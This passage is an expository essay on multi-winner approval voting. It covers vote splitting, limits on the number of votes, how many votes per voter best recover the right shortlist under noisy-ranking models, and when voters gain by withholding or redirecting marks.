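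In one of Brams and Kilgour's examples, ten voters fill two places. Four approve a and b, three approve only c and three approve only d. Unlimited approval elects a and b with four votes each. If each vote is split equally among the candidates the voter approves, c and d win with three points each, against two each for a and b. Six voters then get a winner they approve, instead of four. When Brams and Kilgour used the split vote to recount a real election with 24 candidates for 12 places, two of the 12 winners changed. They caution that people might have voted differently had they known their votes would be divided.

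WordDisk's *Satisfaction approval voting* reports that Peoria, Illinois, has used split votes to elect its city council since 1991, with at most five marks per voter. The Hugo Awards for science fiction also split votes when counting nominations, as part of a defence against slates.

### What splitting costs

Splitting one point equally among the options a voter marks gives every ballot the same number of points, but not the same influence. If a voter marks s of m options, each marked option gains 1/s of a point on each unmarked one. There are s(m - s) such pairs, so the ballot's total effect is m - s, which falls with each additional mark. With six options, the total is 5 for a voter who marks one option and 1 for a voter who marks five.

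| Marks on the ballot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited approval | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Split vote | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Net split vote | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The split vote overcorrects in a small pool, where a person who marks one option has five times the total effect of a person who marks five. It works much better in a large pool. With 200 options, the total effect is 199 for a person who marks one and 190 for a person who marks ten.

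The net split vote in the last row makes the totals exactly equal. Kilgour proposed it for elections in which the number of winners is not fixed, where ordinary scores always favour a longer list. Each voter has one positive point to share among the marked options and one negative point to share among the blanks. A marked option therefore gains 1/s + 1/(m - s) on an unmarked one, which equals m/(s(m - s)). There are s(m - s) such pairs on the ballot, so the gains add up to m however many options the voter marks.

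Even this does not settle what equal say should mean. In the contest between B1 and A2 for the last place, each of the 92 voters who separate them counts for one under unlimited approval. Under the split vote, those who marked two options count for half a point each and those who marked three count for a third. Making whole ballots equal therefore gives these voters unequal weight in the comparison that decides the place. No weighting can avoid this unless all the ballots separate the same number of pairs.

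Equal weight in each comparison seems to me the wrong phrase for a slogan but the better default for a panel of judges.

If one judge finds ten entries good and another finds two, there is no obvious reason to give each of the second judge's approvals more weight. The case for giving every ballot the same total weight is stronger when residents are dividing a budget, because each approval is closer to a claim on shared money.

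The definition of satisfaction behind the split vote is also open to doubt. A voter who approves ten options can be at most 30% satisfied with a list of three, even if they approve all three. Kilgour describes a modified score that divides by the number of approved options or the number of winners, whichever is smaller. Under that score, a voter who approves the whole list is fully satisfied, and once a voter has approved as many options as there are places, further approvals no longer dilute the ballot.

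Splitting votes can cause similar options to lose. In another example from Brams and Kilgour, five voters approve a, four approve b and three approve c, and there are two places. If a near-copy of a enters, unlimited approval elects a and its copy. With split votes, those two get 2.5 points each, and b and c win. Brams and Kilgour welcome this because it discourages copies and because seven of the 12 voters now have a winner they approve. But the largest group has lost its only place because somebody entered a similar option, which its members could not prevent.

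Splitting votes also doesn't always represent more people. Brams and Kilgour give an example with 13 voters and two places to fill. Two voters approve a, five approve a and b, and six approve c, d and e. Splitting the votes elects a and b, so six voters have no approved winner. Unlimited approval elects a and one of c, d and e, so every voter has one.

Splitting also changes who benefits from differences in marking habits. The table applies it to the two sets of ballots from the previous section.

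| Count | A's supporters mark generously | B's supporters mark generously |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited approval | A1, A2, A3 | C, B1, B2 |
| Split vote | B1, B2 and one of A1, A2, A3 | A1, C and one of B1, B2 |

No group now takes the whole list, which is an improvement, but marking more options puts a group at a disadvantage. When A's supporters mark three or four options each, their 43 ballots yield one place, while the 49 people who mark only B1 or B2 get two. This gives voters a reason to cast bullet votes deliberately.

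### Weights between one and 1/s

Unlimited approval and the split vote both belong to a family of rules that Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz (2009) study in *Size approval voting*. These rules give each mark a weight that depends on s, the number of options marked on the ballot. The weight cannot be negative and cannot rise as s grows. A constant weight gives unlimited approval, and a weight of 1/s gives the split vote. An organiser who finds unlimited approval too generous to long ballots and the split vote too harsh could choose a weight between them, such as 1/√s.

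The net split vote does not belong to this family. Its weights are proportional to 1/(s(m - s)), so they rise again once a voter has marked more than half the pool.

Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz's conditions characterise the whole family, which leaves the choice of weights open. Endriss (2025), in *Approval-Based Scoring Rules*, narrows the family to the split vote with two conditions. *Faithfulness* requires that if only one person votes, the winners are exactly the options that person marked. *Splitting* requires that the result be the same whether k voters each mark a different single option or all of them mark all k of those options.

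The splitting condition is meant to stop people from creating extra support by spreading their votes. Suppose three voters mark a, b and c, one each, and two others mark d. Then d leads by two votes to one. If the first three agree to mark all of a, b and c, unlimited approval puts each of these ahead of d by three to two, whereas d still leads under the split vote. Keeping d ahead is attractive if the three were trading votes. But if they sincerely approve all three options, the condition requires d to stay ahead even though a, b and c each have more supporters, so a group looking for widely acceptable options should reject it.

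### Forced votes and unused approvals

An exact-v ballot requires every voter to choose exactly v of the m options, so each voter separates v(m - v) pairs and has the same weight in each of them. This avoids the conflict between weighting ballots equally and weighting comparisons equally. However, voters who approve of fewer than v options must vote for some they don't approve of, and those who approve of more than v must leave some out.

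In the worked example, no value of v suits every voter. If voters must choose exactly three options, 57 of them must each vote for one they do not approve. If they must choose exactly two, nobody has to do this, but 43 voters each have one approval they cannot use.

A forced vote carries some information if the voter has a ranking. The 28 people who approve B1 and C must add B2, which they prefer to the three A options. They gain a say in whether B2 beats each A option, but lose their say in whether B1 or C beats B2. A juror with no view about the remaining entries gains nothing from the extra vote and adds an arbitrary vote to the count. Voters who refuse to cast the extra vote may lose their other votes too. In the Duluth election, according to the ballot paper, voters for city commissioners had to mark two first choices or their votes for that office would be void.

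Letting people mark *at most* v options removes the forced votes, but some ballots can again contain more votes than others. It also treats voters differently, since the cap affects only those who approve of more than v options. Venema-Los and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this makes caps hard to justify to voters. A ballot's layout can also impose a cap by accident. Sharbono complained that Fargo's 2024 ballot had only two blank lines for write-in candidates, although he wanted to approve more and was entitled to.

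A cap also does not necessarily weaken the group it restricts. In the worked example, a limit of two affects only the 43 supporters of A. It removes 27 votes for A3, which had no chance anyway, and 16 votes for C. C then loses its place to A2, which gives A's supporters a second place on the list.

### Options that few voters see

In a large pool, there is inequality between options as well as between voters, because some options get far more attention than others. An option's approval score then depends on both how many people looked at it and how many of them liked it.

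| Option | Voters who looked | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Y | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 100% |

The options rank X, Y, Z by approval score and Z, Y, X by approval rate. Y gets a lower score because few voters know it, while Z has the highest rate based on three people's opinions.

One compromise is to pull each rate towards the average for the pool, so that options with few viewers need more than a handful of approvals to stand out. If the average is 30%, the organiser might add 20 imaginary viewers to every option, six of whom approve. The adjusted rates are 51% for Y, 39% for Z and 30% for X. The number of imaginary viewers depends on how much evidence the organiser thinks an option should need, and choosing it before seeing the votes is fairer.

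Weighting ballots by size does not solve the problem of voters who look at only some of the options. Suppose a voter looks at 20 of 200 options and marks five. The ballot favors a marked option over an unmarked one in 975 pairs, but the voter has compared both options in only 75 of them. In the other 900, a marked option gains on one that the voter never saw. Any count that treats a blank as a "no" has this effect, with or without weighting.

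To calculate approval rates, the organiser has to know which options each voter considered. The ballot can include a "not looked at" answer, or voting software can record which options each voter opens. But the people who open an option may be those who were already inclined to like it, so its approval rate may be higher than if every voter had considered it.

Assigning options to voters at random removes that bias. If 300 voters each judge 20 of the 200 options, the organiser can have exactly 30 voters judge each option, and scores and rates then give the same order. However, this increases chance error. If 50% of all voters would approve one option and 40% would approve another, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the true gap of 10 points.

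## How many votes should each voter have?

A small electorate can produce the wrong shortlist by chance, and how often this happens depends partly on how many votes each person has. If there are 50 options, voters with one vote each can show only which option they like most, and voters who cast 49 votes each show only which one they reject. Some number in between should produce the right list with the fewest voters. Calculating that number requires a definition of the right list and an account of how voters' choices differ from it.

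### Votes as noisy measurements

Researchers usually start by assuming that the options have a true order, which each voter perceives imperfectly. The Marquis de Condorcet described a process of this kind more than two centuries ago, and C. L. Mallows rediscovered it in 1957, as Caragiannis and Micha (2017) recount in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*. A voter considers every pair of options separately and puts the better one first with a probability p of at least one half. If the judgements contradict each other (x over y, y over z, z over x), the voter discards them all and starts again.

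Nobody literally forms opinions like this, but the process leads to a simple formula, now called the Mallows model. The probability that a voter holds a particular ranking is proportional to

φ^d

where d is the number of pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order and φ = (1 - p)/p. If φ is 0, every voter reports the true order. If φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely and the votes contain no information. At φ = 0.5, each additional wrong pair makes a ranking half as likely.

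When residents want different things, there may be no true order, so Garg and colleagues define the right list as the one a very large electorate would choose. They then study how quickly a growing sample of voters arrives at that list. Their method works for any pattern of rankings, including the Mallows model.

### Learning rates

Take two options i and j, of which i would be ahead in a full count. Let a be the share of voters who mark i but not j, and b the share who mark j but not i. Garg and colleagues show that the chance of a sample of n voters getting the pair wrong shrinks exponentially as n grows, at the rate

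r = -log(2√(ab) + 1 - a - b)

They call r the learning rate. The logarithm is natural, and the chance of an error is at most e^(-rn). The expression in brackets equals 1 - (√a - √b)², so a ten-point lead gives a much higher r when it is 10% against 0% than 50% against 40%.

Suppose the residents of a large city hold the five rankings of the worked example in the same proportions, and a random sample of them votes on an exact-v ballot. A1 leads B2 whether people have one, two or three votes. With two votes, 51% mark A1 but not B2, and 21% mark B2 but not A1. Then 2√(0.51 × 0.21) is 0.6545, the bracket is 0.6545 + 1 - 0.72 = 0.9345, and r is 0.0677. The last column of the table gives the sample size at which the bound on the error falls to 1%.

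| Votes per person | Mark only A1 | Mark only B2 | r | Voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 21% | 0.0038 | about 1,220 |
| 2 | 51% | 21% | 0.0677 | about 68 |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | 0.0002 | about 23,000 |

With a second vote, 24% of voters add A1 and none add B2. With a third, everyone who ranks B1 first also votes for B2, which nearly eliminates the difference. Giving each voter one more or one fewer vote can matter far more than a tenfold increase in turnout.

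The learning rate for a whole shortlist is the rate for the hardest pair of options to tell apart, where one belongs on the shortlist and the other does not. Finding a shortlist takes fewer voters than finding a full ranking because the order of the options within the list does not matter.

### From W votes to half the pool

In the Mallows model, the hardest pair is always the same: the option in place W of the true order and the one just below it. Caragiannis and Micha use a fact about neighbours in the true order that simplifies the choice of v. If a voter's ranking has two such neighbours the right way round, swapping them makes the ranking exactly φ times as likely. It follows that b = φa for this pair, and the learning rate becomes

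r = -log(1 - a(1 - √φ)²)

An organiser can change a but not φ, so the best v is the one at which the most ballots mark exactly one of these two options.

When noise is low, most voters rank the two options close to places W and W + 1, so a ballot with W votes is most likely to separate them. With no noise, only v = W works, because any other choice gives both options the same score. When noise is very high, the two options could be anywhere in a voter's ranking. The chance of separating them is then proportional to v(m - v), the count of pairs from the previous section, and is highest when v is half the pool. With 50 options, one vote separates the pair on about 4% of ballots, and 25 votes do so on 51%.

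Garg and colleagues calculated the best v between these extremes. For one winner, a single vote is best as long as φ is below about 0.5, however many options there are, but with 50 options and φ = 0.999, voters should mark 25. Longer lists follow the same pattern, with W votes best when noise is low and votes for half the pool best when noise is high.

The change is gradual, as the table shows. It lists how often a ballot separates the best option from the second best when the pool is very large, with the highest figure in each column in bold.

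| Votes per person | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **75%** | 36% | 19% |
| 2 | 56% | 52% | 32% |
| 3 | 33% | **56%** | 42% |
| 5 | 9% | 50% | 51% |
| 7 | 2% | 37% | **53%** |
| 10 | 0.3% | 22% | 48% |

At φ = 0.9, a group with one vote per member needs nearly three times as many voters to do as well as a group with seven votes per member. But performance changes little near the best number of votes, and five votes do almost as well as seven. An organiser who is unsure about the noise therefore loses little by choosing a moderate number.

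The figure of half the pool also appears in the theory of unlimited approval voting, for a different reason. *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers* (2024) considers a voter in a single-office election who knows nothing about how others will vote. Such a voter should approve every candidate they rate above their average rating for the field. If the voter's ratings are spread evenly, that means approving half the candidates on average.

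Using the same value of φ for pools of different sizes is risky, because it assumes that people become much better judges as the pool grows. In the φ = 0.8 column, three votes remain best no matter how large the pool gets, because at a fixed φ each new option joins at the bottom of the true order, where it hardly interferes with the contest at the top. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) warn researchers about using a fixed φ in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*. By a formula they cite, a voter at φ = 0.8 gets about 35% of pairs wrong when there are 10 options but only about 7% when there are 100. (Pure guessing gets 50% wrong.)

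Boehmer and colleagues found that real rankings fit a version of the model in which φ rises with the number of options, so that the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order stays the same. In that version, each new option has random quality, and adding it moves all the options closer together. This describes an open call for proposals better, and it implies that the best v grows with the pool.

### The evidence from real rankings

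To find out which v would have been best in practice, Garg and colleagues needed elections in which people had ranked the options. A ranking shows which options a voter would have marked with one vote, two votes and so on, assuming a different ballot would not have changed the voter's mind.

Garg and colleagues' most striking case is a 2016 participatory budgeting vote in Boston, for which they had 4,173 ballots ranking each voter's top four of eight projects. They drew random samples of these voters and checked how often the samples picked the project that won the full count. Samples of 400 voters missed the winner 20% of the time with one vote each, and 0.1% of the time with two or three votes each. The winner was often in voters' top three without being first, while the runner-up was often outside the top three. The researchers chose Boston as an illustration because every type of ballot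 they compared produced the same winner in the full count, so it should not be treated as a typical election.

The full collection has 33 sets of rankings: five participatory budgets from American cities, and 28 sets from a public library of preference data, which range from Glasgow council elections to a survey about sushi. For each set and each possible number of winners, Garg and colleagues found the v with the highest learning rate, which gave them 241 cases. They then fitted an equation to predict the best v:

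v = -0.17 + 0.91W + 0.27m - 0.045Wm

They conclude that cities have given residents too few votes. Residents typically get four or five, although 6 to 10 of some 15 to 20 projects may win funding. They recommend about six votes per voter when there are about four places and more than ten options. More generally, they advise moving the number of votes towards half the number of options.

The published equation supports this advice only weakly. For four places, it gives 4.5 votes with 12 options and 5.3 with 20. For one place and ten options, it gives three votes, which is more than one but well under half the options. For eight places among 20 projects, it gives 5.3 votes, about what cities already use.

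The equation also fits loosely, with an R² of 0.27. The numbers of places and options therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the best v. The rest depends on features of each election that an organiser cannot know beforehand, such as whether the runner-up is a polarising project.

There is almost no evidence for large pools. Half of the 28 library sets have five options, and none has more than 14. Two of the city votes had over 20 projects, but residents ranked only ten of them in one city and five in the other, so no v above those numbers could come out as best. This may be why the equation gives such low figures for 20 projects. Six votes for four places among about a dozen options is a sensible reading of the data, since in theory more than W votes works better in noisy elections, and a slight excess does little harm. For 200 options, the recommendation is based on the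 Mallows model alone.

### When the number of votes changes the answer

Comparing learning rates makes sense only if every v would produce the same list given enough voters. Otherwise, one ballot may just be faster at reaching a different list. Garg and colleagues call this condition design invariance and show that it holds exactly when each option on the list is more likely than each option off it to be a voter's first choice, to be in the voter's top two, and so on for every rank except the last.

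This is a strong condition, and polarised opinion easily breaks it. Garg and colleagues give an example with five voters and two places.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | D, C, B, A |
| 1 | B, C, D, A |

With one vote each, A and D win. With two votes each, B and C win. A and D each have devoted supporters but are the last choice of at least two voters, while B and C are nobody's last choice. If a thousand times as many people voted in the same proportions, both results would be more secure, but they would still disagree. The result in the worked example also depends on the number of votes, since C is fifth with one vote per person and first with three. That group cannot choose the number of votes by calculating learning rates, because it must first decide whether it wants C on the list.

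None of the 33 sets of rankings meets the condition strictly. Garg and colleagues argue that it often holds approximately, since on average 92% of the top four options under one vote are also in the top four under two votes. Gelauff and Goel found less agreement over a wider range of v. Using ranked ballots from 31 participatory budgets, they worked out what each voter would have marked with one to five votes and compared how the city would have spent its money. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same division of the budget), one vote and two votes scored 0.91, while one vote and five votes scored 0.76. They concluded that the choice of v affects the outcome more than the choice between several ways of scoring a ranking does.

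The assumption is therefore reasonable for choosing between four votes and five, but not between one and five. Garg and colleagues doubt there is a principled reason to prefer four votes to eight when 6 to 10 projects will win out of more than 20. Elections with organised parties may be an exception, because Venema-Los and colleagues found that a cap can improve representation there.

### Giving voters different numbers of votes

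An organiser could also give different voters different numbers of votes, which makes it much easier to recover a complete ranking. Caragiannis and Micha prove that if every voter has the same number of votes, v, the number of voters required grows exponentially with the number of options. This is because any v is either so small that almost no ballot includes either of the two worst options, or so large that almost every ballot includes both of the best two. In either case, there is little evidence of which of the two is better.

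Their remedy is to draw a random number between 1 and m - 1 for each voter and ask for that many marks. Voters with one mark identify the best option, voters with two marks identify the top two, and comparing these results shows which option is second. The same comparison with larger ballots gives the rest of the ranking. With random ballot sizes, the number of voters needed grows only as a power of the number of options.

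The difference is huge even with 50 options. If voters judge pairs correctly with probability 0.75, the proof implies that any fixed v needs at least 70 billion voters for a 75% chance of finding the true order. In simulations with random v, 800 voters were enough for 90% accuracy. More reliable voters (p = 0.95) reduced that number to 250, and less reliable ones (p = 0.6) raised it to 2,250.

Caragiannis and Micha also tried dividing the voters evenly among the possible ballot sizes instead of drawing sizes at random. This was more accurate when voters were reliable, because a random draw for so few people leaves some sizes unused. When voters were less reliable, it made no real difference. If some voters are better judges than others, the organiser should still decide at random who gets which size, because otherwise the best judges might all receive ballots with one mark or 49.

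Most of the advantage of mixing ballot sizes disappears when the goal is a shortlist, which needs much less information than a full ranking. Garg and colleagues prove that mixing ballot sizes never speeds up the comparison of any one pair of options. In the Mallows model, the hardest pair to compare is the same for every number of votes per voter, v, so some fixed v always does at least as well as a mixture for choosing W options.

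In real elections the hardest pair may change with v, and a mixture of ballot sizes can then be faster. Garg and colleagues found 16 cases in their data where mixing two ballot sizes beat using either one alone. In eight of these, the mixture also beat the best single v. For example, in a participatory budgeting election in Durham, North Carolina, a mixture of three and four votes was better than any fixed number for filling two places.

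The organiser can get this benefit while treating all voters the same, because any mixture of ballots has a corresponding scoring rule that is at least as fast and is the same for everyone. Instead of giving half the voters three votes and the other half four, the organiser can give every voter three full votes and one half vote. The drawback is that each voter has to say which of their four choices is the weakest. For a public vote, this rule seems much easier to defend than a lottery over how many votes people receive.

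### Are the highest scores the best estimate?

So far we have simply added up the votes. But if votes are noisy evidence of which option is best, a more elaborate calculation might get more information from the same ballots. Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, ask when the option with the most marks is also the one most likely to be the best. They assume that every voter marks the same number of options.

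In the Mallows model described above, the two always coincide. Take any possible true ranking with x first and y some number of places lower, g, and compare it with the same ranking after x and y change places. Count how often the ballots contradict each ranking by marking a lower option and leaving a higher one blank. Procaccia and Shah show that the swap raises this count by

g × (score of x - score of y)

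Therefore, if x has more marks than y, every ranking with x on top fits the ballots better than its counterpart with y on top. An option's chance of being the best rises with its number of marks, so the W options with the most marks are also the list most likely to include the best one.

This depends on measuring error by the number of wrong pairs. Procaccia and Shah tried four other measures of the distance between two rankings, such as the number of positions in which they differ, and found ballots for which simple counting is suboptimal. In one example, five voters mark two of four options each. Two mark b and c, and the others mark a and d, a and b, and a and c. Options a, b and c have three marks each, but under three of the measures, b and c are tied as most likely to be best and a is less likely. Simple counting leaves out which options appear together on a ballot, and that information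 affects these likelihoods.

With a single vote, or with m - 1 votes, there are no such combinations to ignore, and counting is optimal under very mild conditions. For numbers of votes in between, Procaccia and Shah found that the possible gain over counting was small. They took data in which online workers had ranked four pictures by the number of dots, or four states of a sliding puzzle by distance from the solution, and kept only each worker's top two. Each contest had about 20 voters. A method that had learned the actual pattern of errors from 90% of the contests improved on simple counting by at most 4.5%.

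That method required estimating the probability of each of six possible ballots. With 20 options and five votes, there are 15,504 possible ballots, and no organiser has enough data to estimate all their probabilities. A group with a fixed ballot size should just count the marks.

When voters instead choose how many options to mark, the number they mark may be evidence of how much they know. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, study tasks with one correct answer, where voters mark every answer they consider possible. People who know the answer mark fewer options than people who are guessing, so the best estimate gives less weight to ballots with more marks. On three image-labelling datasets, this weighting beat simple counting.

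This is an argument, unrelated to fairness, for the decreasing weights described in the previous section. It applies only if long ballots are a sign of doubt. A juror who marks 15 books may be unsure which is best or may have liked all 15, and only doubt is a reason to discount the ballot.

### How much work voters will do

Learning rates measure efficiency per voter, but choosing 25 options takes more effort than choosing a favourite. Garg and colleagues don't account for this extra effort and suggest it as a topic for further research.

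In Gelauff and Goel's data from 121 ballots, an additional selection was associated with nearly twice as large an increase in median voting time as an additional project on the ballot. Neither more selections nor longer lists of projects made people give up more often. However, the comparison is between different cities, which may also have recruited voters differently, and few of the ballots involved selecting close to half of a large pool.

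More recently, Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026), in *Query-Based Committee Selection*, try to account for voters' effort by fixing the total amount an organiser's questions can require. The organiser can, for example, ask voters to pick their favourite from a set of options or to divide the set into a better half and a worse half. In simulations with 100 voters, 100 options and 50 places, the most efficient method was to ask everybody to split the pool in half, then split each half again, and so on. Some other methods needed about ten times as much effort to find exactly the same winners as a Borda count of full rankings.

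Whether this further supports marking half the pool depends on how much effort each question takes. Zimet and colleagues' formula for human voters assigns 200 units of effort to splitting 100 options in half and 152 to naming one favourite. They also considered a formula based on the number of options a voter has to pick out, which would give 50 and 1, but they did not run the simulations with it. The real effort probably lies between the two formulas' estimates, because a voter has to look through all 100 options in either case. The simulations also selected exactly half the pool, which favours questions about halves, so their results may not apply to choosing a shortlist of five from 100.

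The number of votes could also depend on how close the contest is. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) studies a procedure in which voters name their next-best option, one at a time, until the remaining answers cannot change the winner. It compares the number of questions asked with the minimum that someone who already knew all the rankings would need to establish the winner. The ratio between the two grows more slowly than the number of options for many rules that give points for each rank. It grows at least in proportion to the number of options for rules that always elect the Condorcet winner, so those rules can require many more questions than necessary.

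## How do voters gain by withholding or redirecting votes?

So far, the voters in the worked example have marked every option they approve, or their top few when the ballot limits them. Some could get a shortlist they like better by leaving an approved option blank. If there are only two places to fill, unlimited approval shortlists C and A1, with 52 and 51 marks, and leaves out B1, with 49. The 28 voters who approve both B1 and C prefer B1. If four of them leave C blank, C drops to 48 and B1 takes its place.

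Truncation means leaving an approved option blank to help one the voter prefers. Here it produces a bullet vote, a ballot that marks only one option although the rules allow more.

With three places, the same tactic hurts the voters who use it. B1 makes the list even without the tactic. If all 28 voters stop marking C, C falls to 24 marks and A2 takes its place with 43, so these voters get their fifth choice instead of their second.

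### When a change of ballot pays

Suppose g voters remove their marks from a listed option y, and let z be the strongest option off the list. If y leads z by fewer than g votes, z replaces y and the rest of the list stays the same. If the lead is larger, nothing changes. The group therefore gains only if it prefers z to y. Voters who mark options from the top of their ranking downwards will already have marked z if they prefer it to y. Truncating their votes therefore helps them only when the strongest option off the list is one they have marked and prefer to y. It does not help a favourite that is safely on the list or far below the cut. A single voter can affect the result only if the gap is one vote or none.

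Voters can also gain by adding marks. With three places, A2 trails B1 by six votes. The eight voters who approve C and A1 prefer A2 to B1. If seven of them also mark A2, even without approving of it, A2 reaches 50 votes and replaces B1.

Other voters can respond, however. In the earlier example with two places, if all 28 voters dropped C to let B1 in, the 27 voters who rank A1 first could add C, because they prefer it to B1. C would then have 51 marks, and B1 would be out again.

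Under unlimited approval, voters who value each option separately have no reason to abandon a favourite, because marking it can only put it on the list in place of something they like less. A cap on votes can give them a reason. With one vote each, B2 takes the last place with 21 votes. If six of the eight voters who rank C first vote for A2 instead, A2 gets 22 votes and replaces B2, which those six like less than A2.

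### When honest marking is safe

Under unlimited approval, voters gain nothing by withholding or redirecting votes if they see every option as either good or bad and only want as many good ones on the list as possible. A mark that brings a good option onto the list displaces either a bad option, which is a gain, or another good one, which makes no difference. A mark for a bad option can only hurt or make no difference. Marking exactly the good options is therefore at least as good as any other ballot, whatever everyone else does. This property is called strategy-proofness, and Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, cite it as a known result for such yes-or-no preferences. If the 28 voters thought B1 and C equally good, dropping C to let B1 in would gain them nothing.

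The result fails once voters like some approved options more than others. It also becomes unclear which vote is honest, because a voter who ranks six options can mark any number of them from the top down and still be sincere. The best number to mark depends on how others vote. The political scientist Richard Niemi wrote in 1984 that having several sincere strategies "almost begs the voter to behave strategically" (quoted in Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues, 2019, *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*).

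A cap on votes can give even voters with yes-or-no preferences a reason to vote strategically. Suppose a juror approves x, y and z but has only two votes. If x is sure of a place while y and z are near the cut, the juror should mark y and z. If y is the safe one, the juror should mark x and z. The best ballot depends on which options are safe, so the juror needs to forecast the result. When a ballot requires exactly v marks, voters who approve fewer than v options are also tempted to put their surplus marks on options with no chance of being shortlisted.

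How much could a voter gain without any forecast? *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* considers voters who know only which results are possible after each ballot they might cast. A rule is obviously manipulable if a dishonest ballot improves the best or the worst of those results. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* proves that, for a single winner and a fixed tie-break, an exact-v ballot has this flaw only when

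n ≤ (m - 2) / (m - v)

The ten jurors who each reject two of 50 entries, and so leave the choice to the tie-break, meet this condition. If the tie-break favours the oldest entrant, a juror who wants someone younger can reject that entrant. Ten jurors who each mark five of 50 entries are far from meeting it, so with a moderate number of votes, tactical voting depends on knowing something about the other ballots.

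### The best ballot in a large electorate

Laslier and Van der Straeten (2016), in *Strategic Voting in Multi-Winner Elections with Approval Balloting*, work out how a voter with a good forecast should vote. They assume that the voter values a list as the sum of its options' values. They also assume a tiny probability, ε, that the count records any given mark or blank wrongly, so no result is completely certain. If two options' expected scores differ by d votes, a tie between them takes at least d errors, so its probability shrinks in proportion to ε^d. When ε is very small, the closest contest therefore matters far more than any other.

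It follows that a voter can judge each option by its most likely tie. An option that expects to make the list is most likely to tie with the strongest expected loser, and one that expects to miss it is most likely to tie with the weakest expected winner. The best ballot follows two instructions:

- Mark an expected winner if you prefer it to the strongest expected loser.
- Mark an expected loser if you prefer it to the weakest expected winner.

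Residents of the large city discussed earlier have the rankings from the worked example. There are three places, and everyone expects the result that sincere voting would produce. B1 is the weakest expected winner, and A2 is the strongest expected loser.

| Share of voters | Ranking, best first | Sincere ballot | Best ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | A1, A2, A3, C, B1, B2 | A1, A2, A3 | A1, A2, A3 |
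| 16% | A2, A1, C, A3, B1, B2 | A2, A1, C | A2, A3 |
| 28% | B1, C, B2, A1, A2, A3 | B1, C | B1, C, A1 |
| 21% | B2, B1, C, A1, A2, A3 | B2, B1 | B2, B1, C, A1 |
| 8% | C, A1, A2, B1, B2, A3 | C, A1 | C, A1, A2 |

Two of the best ballots are insincere. The 28% mark A1 but skip B2, which they like more, because A1's likeliest rival is A2, and they prefer A1 to A2. B2's likeliest rival is B1, their favourite, so a mark for B2 could only do harm. For similar reasons, the 16% skip two options they approve of and mark A3, which they don't approve of. Laslier and Van der Straeten prove that insincere ballots can be best whenever there are at least two places and at least two options must be left out. With a single place, or only one option to leave out, a sincere ballot is always among the best.

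If everyone votes this way, A1 gets marks from 84% of voters, C from 57% and A2 from 51%, while B1 stays at 49% and loses its place. The forecast was wrong, but if voters revise it and apply the rule again, the same three options win. Laslier and Van der Straeten show that when the forecast matches the resulting votes, the winners are exactly the options that at least half the voters mark. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is always among them. In the example, this keeps C on the shortlist, but the 49% of voters who rank B1 or B2 first get neither option.

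The theory does not always predict a single result, because with two or more places to fill, several lists can be stable in this sense, and sometimes none is.

A cap on votes adds a further problem. Voters with v votes should consider the options in order, starting with the option closest to its most likely rival, and stop when their votes run out. An option that nobody expects to do well comes last, however much people like it. Laslier and Van der Straeten illustrate this with 85 voters who fill two places and have two votes each.

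| Voters | Ranking, best first | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | a, b, c, d | a, b |
| 10 | b, c, a, d | b, c |
| 20 | c, d, b, a | c, d |
| 10 | c, b, a, d | c |

Here b and a win with 55 and 45 votes, and nobody can do better by voting differently. Suppose a fifth option enters that all 85 voters like best. Only the last ten have a vote to spare, so if everyone expects the new option to fail, it gets at most ten votes and does fail. Without a cap, all 85 would also vote for it and give up nothing. This is a strong argument against tight caps when a pool may contain good options that nobody has heard of. The argument is weaker when voters have no forecast of the result, because they have little reason to desert a favourite.

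Laslier and Van der Straeten tested the theory on the 2011 election for the seven-member government of the Swiss canton of Zurich, in which voters could mark up to seven names. In a survey, 502 voters reported their votes and rated the nine registered candidates from 0 to 10. The theory correctly predicted 69% of the 4,518 decisions about whether to mark a candidate. It predicted an average of 4.23 marks per voter, and the actual average was 4.39.

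This is only modest support for the theory. Voters who simply mark the candidates they like will often match its predictions, and the test assumed that voters had foreseen the final scores. The theory failed most clearly in predicting how many voters would use all seven votes. It predicted 12.3%, but the actual share was nearly twice that. Laslier and Van der Straeten suggest that perhaps a tenth of the electorate marked seven candidates just because there were seven seats.

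### What people do in experiments

Experiments can separate honest from tactical voting more clearly, because the researcher decides what each option is worth to the voter. Scheuerman and colleagues gave 129 students four election scenarios with five options each. Each student voted last and could see the totals so far. Two options would win for some students, and three for others. In one scenario, the hypothetical payoffs were 25 cents for E, 10 cents for B, 5 cents for A, and nothing for C or D. C had four votes, the others had three each, and alphabetical order broke ties.

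With two places on the list, a student who marked all three valuable options created a four-way tie, which A and B won, and earned 15 cents. Voting only for E put E and C on the list and earned the student 25 cents. About 24% of the students voted only for E, and 15% marked A, B and E.

Across all scenarios, only 12% of ballots marked every option with a positive value, and 24% were the best possible ballot. Many voters marked their top few options and ignored the totals, a shortcut the researchers call "take the X best".

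Marking only the top one or two options is a shortcut that often works. Scheuerman and colleagues also simulated the same scenarios with up to three voters still to come and ties broken at random. The shortcut had the highest expected value in five of the eight simulations, while marking every option of positive value was best in one. A ballot that would have been ideal if no more votes were coming could be a poor choice when a few were.

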